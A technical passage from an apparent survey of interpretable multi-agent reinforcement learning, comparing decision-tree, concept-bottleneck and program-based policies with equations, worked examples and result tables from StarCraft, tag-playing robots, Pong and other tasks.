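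### What conversion can change

The trained tree is still hard to read because every test may involve every feature and every leaf contributes to every action. To make it readable, Silva and colleagues keep only the feature with the largest weight at each node, divide the threshold by that weight, and make the test yes/no. They also keep only the most probable action at each leaf.

An invented example shows how conversion can change a decision. One node in cooperative navigation has a weight of 0.6 on landmark A's horizontal offset, −0.5 on a teammate's, a threshold of 0.12 and a steepness of 10. "Yes" means move right and "no" means stay put. The landmark is 0.5 to the right and the teammate 0.8 to the right, so the teammate is closer to it. The weighted sum is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, which gives $\mu \approx 0.10$, and the agent stays put about nine times out of ten. Conversion removes the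 teammate's offset, the one feature that let the agent take account of its teammate, and leaves the test "landmark A's offset > 0.2". The agent now always moves right, towards a landmark that its teammate will probably reach first.

How much performance is lost depends heavily on the task. Higher scores are better in every column:

| Policy | Cart pole | Lunar lander | Wildfire, two drones | StarCraft, three units |
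|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Tree before conversion | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Tree after conversion | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Tree fitted to recordings of the best policy | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

Conversion barely reduces performance in cart pole but severely reduces it in lunar lander. The converted trees still outperform those in the last row in every environment, but the trees in that row were trained by plain imitation, a much weaker baseline than VIPER.

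In the last two tasks, each drone or unit acts on its own copy of the same policy. The converted wildfire tree never sends a drone south or east because the simulated fires always spread from southeast to northwest. A firefighter who read the tree would presumably reject it at once, even though it scores more than twice as well as the neural network.

### Removing the need for conversion

More recent methods try to train the same tree that experts will inspect. SYMPOL, the method in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), uses PPO to train trees with hard, single-feature tests from the start. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that SYMPOL was consistently among the best readable methods on control tasks, all of them single-agent, and earned much higher rewards than other tree methods on several of them.

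Paleja and colleagues' *Interpretable Discrete Control Trees* use a similar idea for the cooking game Overcooked. Each node applies a hard test to one feature while the agent plays, but the algorithm calculates the gradient as if that test were still a sigmoid, which is called the straight-through trick. The gradient is therefore for a slightly different tree from the one that acted, which may be one reason these trees are difficult to train.

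Paleja and colleagues found that large trees learned better than small ones, so they trained trees with 256 leaves and then shortened them by *contextual pruning*. The pruning algorithm works down from the root and tracks the values each feature can still have at each node. If a threshold lies outside that range, the test always gives the same result, and the algorithm removes it along with the branch that no observation can reach. For example, if the root tests whether the agent is holding an onion, repeating that test further down the "yes" branch is redundant. Pruning doesn't change the agent's behaviour, and it produced trees with two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other.

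A policy with two leaves makes a single test, which is about as readable as a policy can be. But the leaves hold probabilities, so a reader can't always tell which action comes next. Paleja and colleagues tried giving each leaf a single fixed action, but could not train those trees to perform as well. The trees are small because they work with high-level inputs and actions. The inputs are 13 yes/no features, and the actions are tasks such as "get an onion", for which a separate planner works out the steps.

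The trees scored 315 and 171 in the two kitchens, while neural policies scored 403 and 295. Part of the gap may come from training, because the neural policies were trained with a varied population of partners and each tree was trained with only one. In the second kitchen, both kinds of learned policy scored well below the scripted cooks that shared ingredients.

*Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (Yang, 2026) keeps the sigmoids but adds a training penalty that pushes each node to put most of its weight on a few features. Yang measures this concentration by converting the sizes of a node's weights into shares $\rho_j$ that add up to 1, then calculating an effective number of features, $1/\sum_j \rho_j^2$. Ten equal weights give 10, and one dominant weight gives a number close to 1.

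In a small version of Pac-Man with 14 inputs, the penalty reduced the average from 9.46 to 1.96, and the agent still cleared the map in every test episode. This is promising, but the evidence is limited to two training runs in each of two single-agent tasks. The small weights also remain in the policy, so a reader who ignores them is doing the conversion mentally and runs the same risk of getting a decision wrong.

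### MIXRTs: soft trees with a memory

MIXRTs applies soft trees to whole teams, using a fairly complex design to improve performance. All agents share the same 32 trees of depth three, each with seven sigmoid tests, and an extra input identifies which agent is deciding.

The trees handle partial observability by carrying information from one step to the next. A node's share for the "yes" branch is

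$$\sigma\big(c + u \cdot o_i^t + v \cdot h_i^{t-1}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $o_i^t$ is agent $i$'s observation, $h_i^{t-1}$ is its hidden state from the previous step, and the rest are learned weights and a constant. Each tree averages the values in its leaves into one number. The 32 numbers form the next hidden state, and weighted sums of them give the agent's Q-values. An agent can therefore act on something it saw earlier, but the reader faces unlabelled numbers again, as with a recurrent network.

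A second set of trees combines the agents' values into a value for the team during training:

$$Q_{tot} \approx \sum_i W_i Q_i$$

The weights $W_i$ are positive and sum to 1. If they are fixed, the team's value is highest when each agent chooses the action with its own highest Q-value. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that MIXRTs has this property, but the proof treats the weights as fixed. The trees that produce the weights also take the agents' Q-values as input, so the guarantee seems weaker than the paper suggests.

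They tested MIXRTs on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit with a limited view, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. On most maps MIXRTs performed close to the best of four neural methods. Win rates on three of the harder maps allow a more exact comparison:

| Agents' own policies and team value | 5 marines against 6 | 3 stalkers and 5 zealots, both sides | 8 marines against 9 |
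|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks, values simply added (VDN) | 74% | 82% | 76% |
| Recurrent networks, mixing trees | 69% | 88% | 79% |
| Recurrent trees, mixing trees (MIXRTs) | 72% | 84% | 85% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the agents use networks or trees. The trees did about as well as the networks, given standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. In cooperative navigation with four or five agents, MIXRTs covered 80% to 90% of the landmarks late in training, while the neural methods fluctuated.

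These results are little evidence for readable policies unless people can read MIXRTs. Liu and colleagues display each node as a strip of coloured cells, one per input. In a battle of three marines against three, one node puts heavy weight on whether a certain enemy is visible and on the agent's own health. High values of these inputs favour attacking that enemy, and low values favour moving west. This makes sense, but it is one of 224 tests, each of which weights every input.

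A reader can't always ignore the inputs ranked as least important. Liu and colleagues tested their ranking by setting some inputs to zero at every step. With five marines against six, removing the most important 5% cut the win rate from 63% to 13%, so the ranking is informative. But removing the least important 5% also lowered it, to 49%, and removing the least important 20% lowered it to 16%.

MIXRTs also has many parameters, from 20,880 on the smallest map to 62,736 on the largest listed. It has fewer than the more elaborate neural methods, but more than VDN, the simplest neural method, on six of the eight maps. Its policies are tree-shaped, but they are probably not much easier to read than a network.

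### What additive values show about a team

The weights $W_i$ are perhaps the most useful part of MIXRTs for an expert. In one battle, two front-line units had weights of about 0.23, while a third that had moved away from its teammates had 0.16. When one of the fighting units died, its weight fell to the lowest in the team.

A plain weighted sum cannot represent a joint effort, such as two agents lifting something that neither can lift alone. Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023), in *NA²Q*, therefore added a term for every pair:

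$$Q_{tot} = f_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i f_i(Q_i) + \sum_{i<j} \alpha_{ij} f_{ij}(Q_i, Q_j)$$

Each function $f$ is a small neural network with one or two inputs, so an expert can plot it as a curve or a heat map without knowing its parameters. The credits $\alpha$ change with the situation.

In a foraging task, some food is too large for one agent to eat. At one step, NA²Q gave two agents credits of 0.02 and 0.03 individually and 0.10 as a pair, which fits what they were doing. In a StarCraft battle of three units against five, it assigned a large contribution to a unit that was luring enemies around while attacking them, and a small one to a unit that ran away. NA²Q was also at or near the top on almost all of 12 StarCraft maps, including one where most rival methods learned no effective strategy.

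Inspectors could use these figures to decide what to examine. For example, if two junctions in a traffic corridor had an unusually large pair term, an engineer could examine their rules together. But the figures are parts of a predicted value, so a badly trained model can credit the wrong agent. The split between individual and pair terms is also somewhat arbitrary, because a pair's function can include part of what one agent contributes alone.

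NA²Q doesn't make the policies readable, because each agent still acts through a recurrent network and the readable formula only helps with training. Liu and colleagues also produce maps of the inputs each agent seems to focus on, but these don't give the rule that turns those inputs into actions.

Modeling larger groups of agents requires many more terms. Ten agents have 10 individual terms and 45 pair terms, and including every group of three would add another 120. Liu and colleagues found that groups of three improved performance, but they stopped at pairs because larger groups are harder to plot. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) represents groups of any size with continued fractions, in which each denominator contains another fraction. Its complexity grows only in proportion to the number of agents, which keeps the formula from becoming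 too long, but an engineer may find a deeply nested fraction harder to interpret than a list of pairs.

### Breeding trees instead of differentiating them

Evolutionary search needs no gradient, because it only compares how well finished candidates perform. Crespi, Custode and Iacca used it in *Towards interpretable policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning tasks* (2022) to train 12 agents to battle 12 opponents on an 80-by-80 grid.

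A list of 500 integers encodes the tests of each tree. Every test compares one feature with one threshold. A set of rules translates the list into tests, using each integer to make one choice. For example, to choose among the 34 available features, the algorithm divides an integer by 34 and uses the remainder. The agents learn actions by Q-learning rather than from the lists.

Each of the 12 agents has its own population of 60 candidate trees, and the search repeats these steps for 40 generations:

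1. Form 60 teams, each with one tree from every population.
2. Let each team play 400 episodes while its members learn which action to take at each leaf.
3. Score each tree by the 70th percentile of its agent's returns, so that clumsy early episodes and lucky ones count for little.
4. Select good trees, recombine and alter their lists, and keep the new versions that score better than their parents.
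5. Copy the best tree from one population into all the others.

That comes to 960,000 episodes, and a complete search took about 30 hours on a 16-core computer.

In seven of ten searches, the final team eliminated all its opponents in more than 90% of test episodes. In the other three, it did so in 79%, 63% and 1%. When all 12 agents had to use the same tests in their decision trees, the best search reached 87%, and four searches produced teams that never eliminated all their opponents. The opponents acted at random, so even the best results are weak evidence of how these teams would do against a competent enemy.

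A larger follow-up, *A Population-Based Approach for Multi-Agent Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Crespi, Ferigo and colleagues, 2023), divided the team into groups with one population per group. These teams won 75% of test episodes on average, compared with 81% for separate populations, but needed fewer parallel searches. Starting from a handwritten tree structure, which is one way to use an expert's knowledge, made no statistically clear difference.

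Of the policies in this group that coordinate more than a few agents, the evolved trees are the most readable. Crespi and colleagues print one tree with 13 tests and describe the agent it controls as a "wing". The agent moves up and to the left until it detects enemies to the right or below, then turns towards them. They also found that the agent had reached one leaf too rarely to learn an action there, so the leaf's action, attacking to the left, is effectively random.

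The tree has another weakness that they don't discuss. When many allies are near the agent, the tree checks only one of eight directions for an adjacent enemy. This may seldom matter, since the untrained leaf is on the same branch, which suggests that the agent rarely reaches it, but an inspector would want to simulate this case.

### Choosing between the routes

| Route | Largest team | How reliably it trained | What an expert reads for each agent |
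|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, converted afterwards | 3 | as well as networks, but conversion can ruin the policy | one tree with single-feature tests |
| Control trees with pruning | 2 | 22% and 42% below neural policies trained differently | two or three leaves |
| MIXRTs | 10 | about as well as networks | 224 weighted tests and a memory |
| NA²Q | 6 or more | at or near the best of the neural methods | contributions to the team; the policy stays neural |
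| Evolved trees | 12 | seven good searches out of ten | 13 single-feature tests in the printed example |

The methods that trained most reliably on difficult team tasks produced the least readable policies. Differences between the tasks may partly explain this, because StarCraft units observe many features and need some memory, while the evolved trees were given prepared features and faced random opponents.

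The groups of ten and twelve agents are larger than the largest coordinated team that Chen and colleagues knew of, which had seven. Chen and colleagues may not have considered MIXRTs interpretable, and the evolved agents received individual rewards but none for cooperation.

None of these team studies compared its policies with MAVIPER's or HYDRAVIPER's, so it is unclear whether skipping the teacher helps a team of small trees. If a project already has good neural policies, HYDRAVIPER seems the safer choice because it took minutes to hours and its trees are short. Direct training makes more sense when the teachers' strategy is too complicated for a small tree to reproduce.

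Work from 2024 to 2026 on hard tests and concentrated weights could make direct training more attractive, but SYMPOL and Yang's penalty still need to be tried on teams. Adding the penalty to MIXRTs would simplify each of its 224 tests but leave their number and the unlabelled memory unchanged.

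## Policies that pass through concepts named by experts

Trees are hard to keep readable when agents observe many features or need memory, as with the 224 weighted tests in MIXRTs. A *concept policy* is still a neural network, but one of its layers must predict quantities named by a domain expert, such as whether an opponent is within range. The later layers choose the action from those predictions. Researchers call the prediction layer a *concept bottleneck* because the agent's observations can affect its action only through that layer.

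Zabounidis and colleagues built such policies for the game of tag in which the robots without concepts drove in circles. They gave the defenders five concepts:

| Concept | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Range | whether an attacker is within 0.8 map units and within 36 degrees of straight ahead |
| Strategy | whether the attackers are sweeping left, sweeping right or acting at random |
| Target | which attacker this defender should pursue |
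| Orientation | the angle to each attacker |
| Position | the distance to each attacker |

Against two attackers, the concepts take up 13 numbers. The target is the attacker that is closest at the start, and it changes only when someone tags that attacker, which stops a defender from switching back and forth between two that are equally close.

The network chooses an action in three steps:

1. The first layers, which include a memory, turn the observation into a list of features, $x$.
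2. The concept layer turns $x$ into the 13 predictions.
3. The final layers turn the predictions into a probability for each action.

If a defender drives right while the attackers sweep left, an engineer can check the Strategy prediction to locate the error. If the prediction is "right", the error is in the first two steps, and if it is "left", the error is probably in the third.

### Training on actions and concepts together

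Training raises a single objective, the usual policy objective minus the concept error:

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\log \pi_\theta(u_a \mid z_a)\,\hat{A}_t\big] - L^c(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ contains all the network's parameters, $z_a$ is agent $a$'s observation and $u_a$ is its action. The *advantage* $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the action was than the critic predicted, so the first term makes successful actions more probable. The second term, $L^c$, sums the errors of the concept predictions. For angles and distances, the error is the squared difference from the true value. For categories, it is the *focal loss*, a classification error designed for rare categories.

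If the network predicts an angle of 0.5 radians and the true angle is 0.2, the squared concept error is 0.09, even if the robot then acts correctly. Zabounidis and colleagues multiplied this error by 10. The simulator supplied the true values during training, and the finished policy doesn't need them.

### A side channel for what the expert left out

If the expert forgets a concept that a good policy needs, the bottleneck blocks that information. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore tested a second design with a *residual*, a set of extra numbers that bypass the concepts and have no assigned meaning. In the two-against-two setting, this policy used nine numbers for concepts and 23 for the residual.

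The residual makes the concepts less trustworthy. If one of its numbers rises and falls with the Range prediction, the final layers can use that copy and ignore Range, and an engineer watching Range would be misled. To discourage this, the network *whitens* the concept and residual numbers, which removes the correlations among them:

$$X' = D\Lambda^{-\frac{1}{2}}D^{\top}(X - \mu)$$

Each row of $X$ holds the numbers for one recorded moment, and $\mu$ holds the average of each number across moments. $D$ and $\Lambda$ hold the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which describes how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. Suppose a concept $c$ and a residual number $r$ both have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Whitening replaces them with $1.49c - 0.75r$ and $1.49r - 0.75c$, which are uncorrelated. Because whitening also changes the concept number,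 the training algorithm measures the concept error after whitening.

In practice the whitening was only partial. Zabounidis and colleagues ran two steps of an iterative method because more steps tended to make training unstable.

Even complete whitening removes only linear correlation. Suppose an attacker is equally likely to be 30 degrees to a robot's left, straight ahead or 30 degrees to its right. A residual that stores the square of the angle (900, 0 or 900) is uncorrelated with the angle, but it still reveals whether the robot is facing the attacker.

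The same research group later measured how much this matters, using image classifiers instead of agents. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) trained networks to identify 200 bird species from concepts such as feather colour. They then replaced each picture's concepts with the true ones, or with those of a random picture. A network that relies on its concepts should fail when given the random ones.

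| Network | Accuracy with its own concepts | With true concepts | With random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 75% | 99% | 2% |
| With a residual | 79% | 93% | 75% |
| With a whitened residual | 79% | 96% | 60% |
| With a residual trained to share little information with the concepts | 76% | 96% | 19% |

The last two networks look equally good when they receive true concepts. When the concepts are random, the whitened network still identifies most of the birds, so it can do so without the true ones. Whitening worked much better on knee X-rays, where random concepts reduced accuracy to 38%, about the same as for the network without a residual. An engineer can't assume that whitening has worked, but can run the random-concept test on any concept policy before deployment. Zabounidis and colleagues did not report this test for their tag policies.

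### Tag with two, three and five players a side

Zabounidis and colleagues trained each kind of policy for 10 million steps against scripted attackers. They then tested two policies of each kind in 100 simulated games each, and ran 20 games with four real robots. The figures in brackets are win rates when an algorithm corrected every wrong concept at every step.

| Game | All concepts, no residual | Three concepts and a residual | No concepts |
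|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2, simulated | 83% (84%) | 51% (55%) | 19% |
| 3 against 3, simulated | 74% (80%) | 55% (57%) | 16% |
| 5 against 5, simulated | 78% (86%) | 32% (40%) | 31% |
| 2 against 2, real robots | 25% (95%) | 10% (0%) | 35% |

In simulation, the policy with all the concepts was clearly the best at every team size. The policy with a residual had only three concepts (Range, Strategy and Target), and its results for the smaller teams varied widely between the two training runs. Some runs did about as well as the policy with all the concepts.

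Most of the benefit came from the angles and distances. A policy with only those two concepts and no residual won 80% of the two-against-two games, while one with only the other three won 23%. Adding a residual to those three raised the win rate to 51%, so the residual recovered some of the missing information.

Each robot already observes every robot's position and orientation, and angles and distances are simple to calculate from these. The concept labels may have helped mainly by training the network to compute those particular quantities. The experiment is good evidence that a bottleneck need not reduce performance. It is weaker evidence that naming concepts improves performance, because Zabounidis and colleagues did not compare their policies with an ordinary neural policy that received the angles and distances as inputs.

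### Correcting the concepts on real robots

The policy with all the concepts did far worse on real robots than in simulation, and its concept predictions showed where the fault was. The mean squared error of its angle predictions rose from 0.10 in simulation to 3.48 on the robots. Always predicting "straight ahead" would give an error of about 3.3 if attackers were equally likely to be in any direction, so the angle predictions were useless. The policy also predicted the wrong target 92% of the time, up from 20% in simulation. Its range predictions were still right about 96% of the time.

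Correcting all the concepts raised wins from 5 in 20 to 19 in 20, a change far too large to be due to chance. Correcting only the angles and distances gave 16 wins, and correcting only the other three concepts gave 4. The final layers evidently worked well on real robots once they received accurate concepts.

An algorithm made these corrections. A person could not correct 13 numbers for each of two moving robots at every step, but an engineer could replace the faulty predictions of angles and distances with a formula, because a motion-capture system was already supplying the robots' positions. The attackers' strategy would be harder to correct because the algorithm relied on access to the script they were following.

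Corrections did not help the policy with a residual, which won 2 games without them and none with them. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that moving to real robots distorted the residual, which nobody can correct. That is plausible, but this policy also had no angle or distance concepts to correct, and the other policy did badly too when its angle and distance concepts stayed wrong.

Experiments on image classifiers give better evidence that a side channel can stop corrections from working. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added noise to pictures and then corrected every concept. Networks that used only the concepts became as accurate as they were on clean pictures. Networks with a side channel did not, because the noise had also changed the information in that channel. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa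 Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) found that correcting concepts improved accuracy when the side channel held 20 numbers but made almost no difference when it held 500. They fixed this by also training the network on examples with corrected concepts. This training method would be worth trying on agents, which often meet conditions missing from their simulator.

### What the expert can and cannot inspect

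Reading the list of concepts can reveal gaps in a policy before anyone runs it. All five concepts in the tag game describe the opposing team, so a defender without a residual has no concept for where its teammate is. An engineer worried about collisions between defenders would notice this gap.

An engineer can also set a concept by hand and see how the policy's behaviour changes. When Zabounidis and colleagues forced Range to "yes", the defenders tried to tag far more often, and forcing Strategy to "left" made them move left. Giving both defenders the same target lowered the win rate, which suggests that the team does better when its members divide the attackers between them. In each test, the concept affected behaviour in the way its name implies.

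Concepts can also help assign responsibility within a team. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes policies in which each agent's actions depend entirely on its concept estimates. If two agents collide, an engineer can compare their estimates to see which agent was wrong about the other's location.

The layers on either side of the concepts remain opaque. The engineer can see that the predicted angle is wrong but not why. The final layers have 19,000 parameters by a rough count, so nobody can work out the next action from the 13 numbers by hand, although they could with a small tree. Without a residual, however, these layers have no memory and no inputs besides the concepts, so the engineer can vary two concepts, hold the rest fixed and plot the resulting actions. This is much easier than exploring a network with a hidden state.

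A subtler problem is that a concept's exact value can carry extra information. Suppose the network predicts Range with a probability of 0.61 when its teammate is on the left and 0.64 when its teammate is on the right. A reader would take both values to mean "probably in range", but the final layers could respond to the difference. Training the whole network together allows this because the same rewards shape the predictions and the actions. The bird study avoided it by training the final layers on true concepts instead of predicted ones.

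### Replacing millions of labels with hundreds

The tag policies needed the true value of every concept at every training step. A simulator can often provide these values for free, but not for a concept such as "this driver is about to turn", which a person may have to judge. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, reduced the number of labels needed for a single agent that receives images. Their method repeats four steps:

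1. Run the current policy and keep a random sample of the situations it reaches, because neighbouring moments look almost the same.
2. Train several concept networks on the labels collected so far, and find the situations where they disagree most.
3. Ask for labels for those situations, and train the main concept layers on all the labels.
4. Freeze the concept layers and train the final layers by reinforcement learning.

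For categorical concepts, the disagreement is the share of networks whose prediction differs from the most common one. If three of five networks predict that a door is open and two predict that it is closed, the disagreement is 0.4. Repeating the cycle matters because a better policy reaches new situations. For example, an agent that has never found the key in a maze provides no pictures of an open door.

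| Task | Labels used by LICORICE | Labels used by the tag method | LICORICE's share of the best reward | The same, with labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 4 million | 100% | 6% |
| Fetching a key to open a door | 300 | 4 million | 99% | 83% |
| Avoiding moving obstacles | 300 | 1 million | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 100% | 22% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | 100% | 13% |

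A person could provide 300 labels in an afternoon, but no people took part in these tests. The labels came from the games' own code or memory, so they contained few of the mistakes that people make. The last column shows the results when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, labelled the images instead. It did badly on velocities and exact coordinates. Current models are much stronger, so these figures probably understate how well automatic labelling now works.

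In Pong, LICORICE earned the full reward even though 24% of its concept predictions were wrong. Many of these errors may be small, because some concepts had hundreds of possible values and only an exact match counted as correct. Still, a high reward does not guarantee that the concepts shown to inspectors are correct, so engineers need to measure concept errors separately.

LICORICE also reduces the information hidden in exact values. The final layers receive only the most probable category for each discrete concept, not its probability, and freezing the concept layers stops the rewards from reshaping them. Nobody has yet shown that a team can learn with so few labels. The situations each agent encounters depend on its teammates' changing policies, so a team might need new labels more often.

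### Concepts in the team's value estimate

An expert may also want names for the ways in which agents cooperate. Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put concepts into the network that combines the agents' Q-values during training:

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_k \alpha_k\big(p_k Q_k^{+} + (1-p_k)Q_k^{-}\big) + f(s)$$

Each of the 16 concepts has a probability $p_k$ of being active in the current state $s$. $Q_k^+$ and $Q_k^-$ are different combinations of the agents' Q-values, the first for when the concept is active and the second for when it isn't. The weight $\alpha_k$ determines how much the concept counts, and $f(s)$ is a baseline.

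Ge and colleagues report that their method's win rates on the hardest StarCraft maps were nearly 20% better on average than those of earlier methods. In one battle, an agent's contribution was large while it was under attack and became strongly negative after it died.

The evidence for readable concepts is much weaker. The stated training loss measures only the error in predicted reward, so nothing ties a concept to a meaning an expert would recognise. Ge and colleagues do not list names for the 16 concepts. They describe how an expert could correct a concept but report no experiment in which one does. As with NA²Q, the combining network is used only in training, so such a correction would have little effect after deployment.

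### Testing concepts that nobody labelled

In *Escaping Local Views*, published in September 2026, Sun and colleagues moved unlabelled concepts into the agents' own decisions. Each agent's hidden state feeds 16 *slots*. For each slot, the network computes one list of numbers for "present", another for "absent", and a probability $p$ that mixes them:

$$c = p\,c^{+} + (1-p)\,c^{-}$$

The agent's Q-values come from a weighted sum of the slots. Training also requires the network to reconstruct the agent's observation from that agent's slots, and the full game state from all the agents' slots together. These requirements keep the slots informative, but they don't make each slot represent one thing.

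The policies won more than 90% of battles on a StarCraft map with eight units against nine, and they generally did better than rival methods on the hardest maps. Reducing the number of slots to eight gave the reader a shorter list but sharply lowered performance on the eight-against-nine map.

Sun and colleagues named the slots afterwards. They measured how much each slot affected the reconstruction of each group of observed features, such as those describing enemy 1. A matching procedure then assigned each group to a different slot. On a map with three units against five, this named 11 of the 16 slots. The procedure must assign a slot to every group, even if no slot represents that group particularly well.

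They next fixed individual slots at "absent" or "present" and played ten battles with each setting. The unmodified team won all ten of its battles. These are some of the results:

| Name given to the slot | Win rate when fixed at "absent" | When fixed at "present" |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0% | 30% |
| The agent's own state | 0% | 60% |
| Enemy 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Direction of movement | 10% | 70% |
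| Enemy 5 | 70% | 80% |
| Teammate 2 | 90% | 90% |

The drops in win rate show that several slots matter to the policy, but not that each slot represents the concept it is named after, because damaging any important part of a network can make the agents lose battles. All five enemies on this map are the same type of unit, yet the agents lost every battle with the "enemy 3" slot disabled and only three in ten with "enemy 5" disabled, possibly because the "enemy 3" slot also carries other information. A more direct test would disable that slot and check whether the agents stop reacting to enemy 3 while still reacting to the others.

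Sun and colleagues came closer to testing whether a slot represents what its name says when they followed one agent's "enemy 1" slot through a battle. The slot's activation fell as enemy 1 moved away, rose when enemy 1 was near, and dropped sharply when enemy 1 died at step 64. This fits the name, but it is only one slot in one battle. Enemies often move together, so the slot may have been tracking the distance to the whole group. Plotting its activation against the distances to the other four enemies would help to tell which.

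A concept's name can be misleading even when people supply the labels. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) found that an early layer trained to represent "airplane" responded to white or grey objects on a blue background. An engineer can still use the labels to count how often a prediction is wrong. For concepts learned without labels, there is no correct answer to compare with, so engineers need a separate experiment to test each name.

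Two slots with the same probability $p$ can also contain different information, because the "present" and "absent" lists change with the agent's history. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues included image networks with the same construction in their tests, and correcting those networks' concepts did not fully work on noisy pictures.

An engineer would also need to check how the agents communicate. In the published equations, the weights on an agent's slots depend on the slots of all its teammates, during both training and use. The agents would therefore have to exchange this information at every step, and a lost radio link could change their actions even if their own observations stayed the same. This exchange could also explain part of the method's advantage when agents can see only a short distance.

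## Policies written as programs

A concept policy names a few quantities and leaves the rest of the calculation in a neural network. A program can name everything it uses. Unlike a tree, it can also store what it has seen in variables, use a loop to repeat a step for every teammate or traffic lane, and include comments that explain its purpose. The following program, invented for illustration, adds a waiting limit to the signal tree that could leave a side street on red indefinitely:

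```
wait[main] = 0, wait[side] = 0     # seconds each road has been on red

Every 20 seconds:
    for each road:
        if the road is on red:  add 20 to wait[road]
        otherwise:              set wait[road] to 0

    if wait[main] >= 100:       green for main
    else if wait[side] >= 100:  green for side
    else if queue[main] > 5:    green for main
    else if queue[side] > 0:    green for side
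    else:                       green for main
```

A tree could apply the same limit only if someone supplied the waiting times as inputs. The program tracks them itself, and its memory is two named numbers, which are much easier to inspect than a recurrent network's hidden state. An engineer can see that neither road stays on red for much longer than 100 seconds. They can also see that the program, like the tree, has the fault of letting the signal change every 20 seconds.

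### Programs copied from neural networks

*Imitation Learning of Logical Program Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi, uses logical formulas to imitate neural policies for Level-Based Foraging. In this task, agents collect fruit on a grid and must work together to pick up a fruit whose level is higher than their own. A grammar generates many small test programs, such as one that checks whether a fruit lies to the east. Decision trees combine these tests into formulas, and 25 formulas vote on each action.

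The programs scored lower than the network on the 5-by-5 grid it was trained on. They did much better than the network on larger grids, although it could run there only with a restricted view. They also ran with up to six agents, while the network was built for two. But when all the agents used the same program, they did worse, apparently because they got in one another's way. An expert would have to read all 25 formulas, and even one is too large for Eberhardinger and colleagues to print in full. They show only the part that makes an agent pick up fruit.

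INTERPRETER, the method of Kohler and colleagues, fits a tree to a single agent's teacher network and converts the tree into Python if-else statements. These programs have no loops or memory, so they are trees in a different notation, but people can easily edit them. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent earned points for killing enemies and rarely brought collected divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of the program, `if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"`. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%.

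They also repaired a Pong program that tested the opponent's height instead of the ball's. The two heights are 99.9% correlated in normal play, so the mistake did not show in the score. Replacing one variable kept that score about the same and prevented it from dropping when the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

Neither repair required retraining, but a one-line edit can have side effects. The new Seaquest line, for example, overrides every line below it in the program, so a careful reader would check what happens when an enemy is directly above the submarine.

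Python notation doesn't make every rule easy to understand, either. Kohler and colleagues also produced a program that copies a human expert's schedule for fertilising maize, which gives a dose of 27 on day 39 after planting, 35 on day 45 and 54 on day 80. The program reproduces every decision, but its first test subtracts the number of days since planting from an amount of nitrogen. An agricultural expert confirmed that the program relies on sensible features, but the original schedule is surely easier to check.

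### Having a language model write the opponents

INTERPRETER needs a trained network to copy. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, a paper from Google DeepMind, had a language model write the policies instead. Their method, CSRO, adapts an older one that trains a new neural network in every round. It works as follows:

1. Start with a set that contains one simple program.
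2. Play the programs in the set against one another and record their average scores.
3. Compute the *equilibrium mixture* $\sigma$, which gives each program a probability such that no program in the set can beat the mixture on average.
4. Give the language model the rules of the game and a description of the programs in the mixture, either as source code or as a summary in words.
5. Ask it to write a *best response*, a program $\pi$ with the highest possible expected score $u$ against an opponent $\pi'$ drawn from the mixture:

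$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \sigma}[u(\pi, \pi')]$$

6. Test the new program against the mixture and, in some variants, refine it.
7. Add the program to the set and return to step 2.

Suppose the game is 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and the first program always plays rock. The model might respond with a program that always plays paper, then with one that always plays scissors. The equilibrium mixture now gives each of the three programs a probability of one third, and no fixed move can beat it. A program with memory can do far better by watching the opponent's first move and winning the other 999 rounds.

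Hennes and colleagues compared three ways of handling step 6. *ZeroShot* uses the model's first program. If the program loses on average, *LinearRefinement* returns the test result to the model for another attempt. It keeps improvements and stops when the program at least breaks even or after ten attempts. *AlphaEvolve* runs an evolutionary search in which the model modifies many programs in parallel. High-scoring programs are more likely to be used to create new ones, and separate subpopulations preserve variety.

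They ran 20 rounds of CSRO with Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored the final mixture against a fixed group of opponents, $\mathcal{P}$. The *aggregate score* is the average result minus the loss to the most damaging opponent, which is the same as adding the worst result to the average:

$$\text{AggScore}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{\pi' \in \mathcal{P}} u(\pi, \pi') + \min_{\pi' \in \mathcal{P}} u(\pi, \pi')$$

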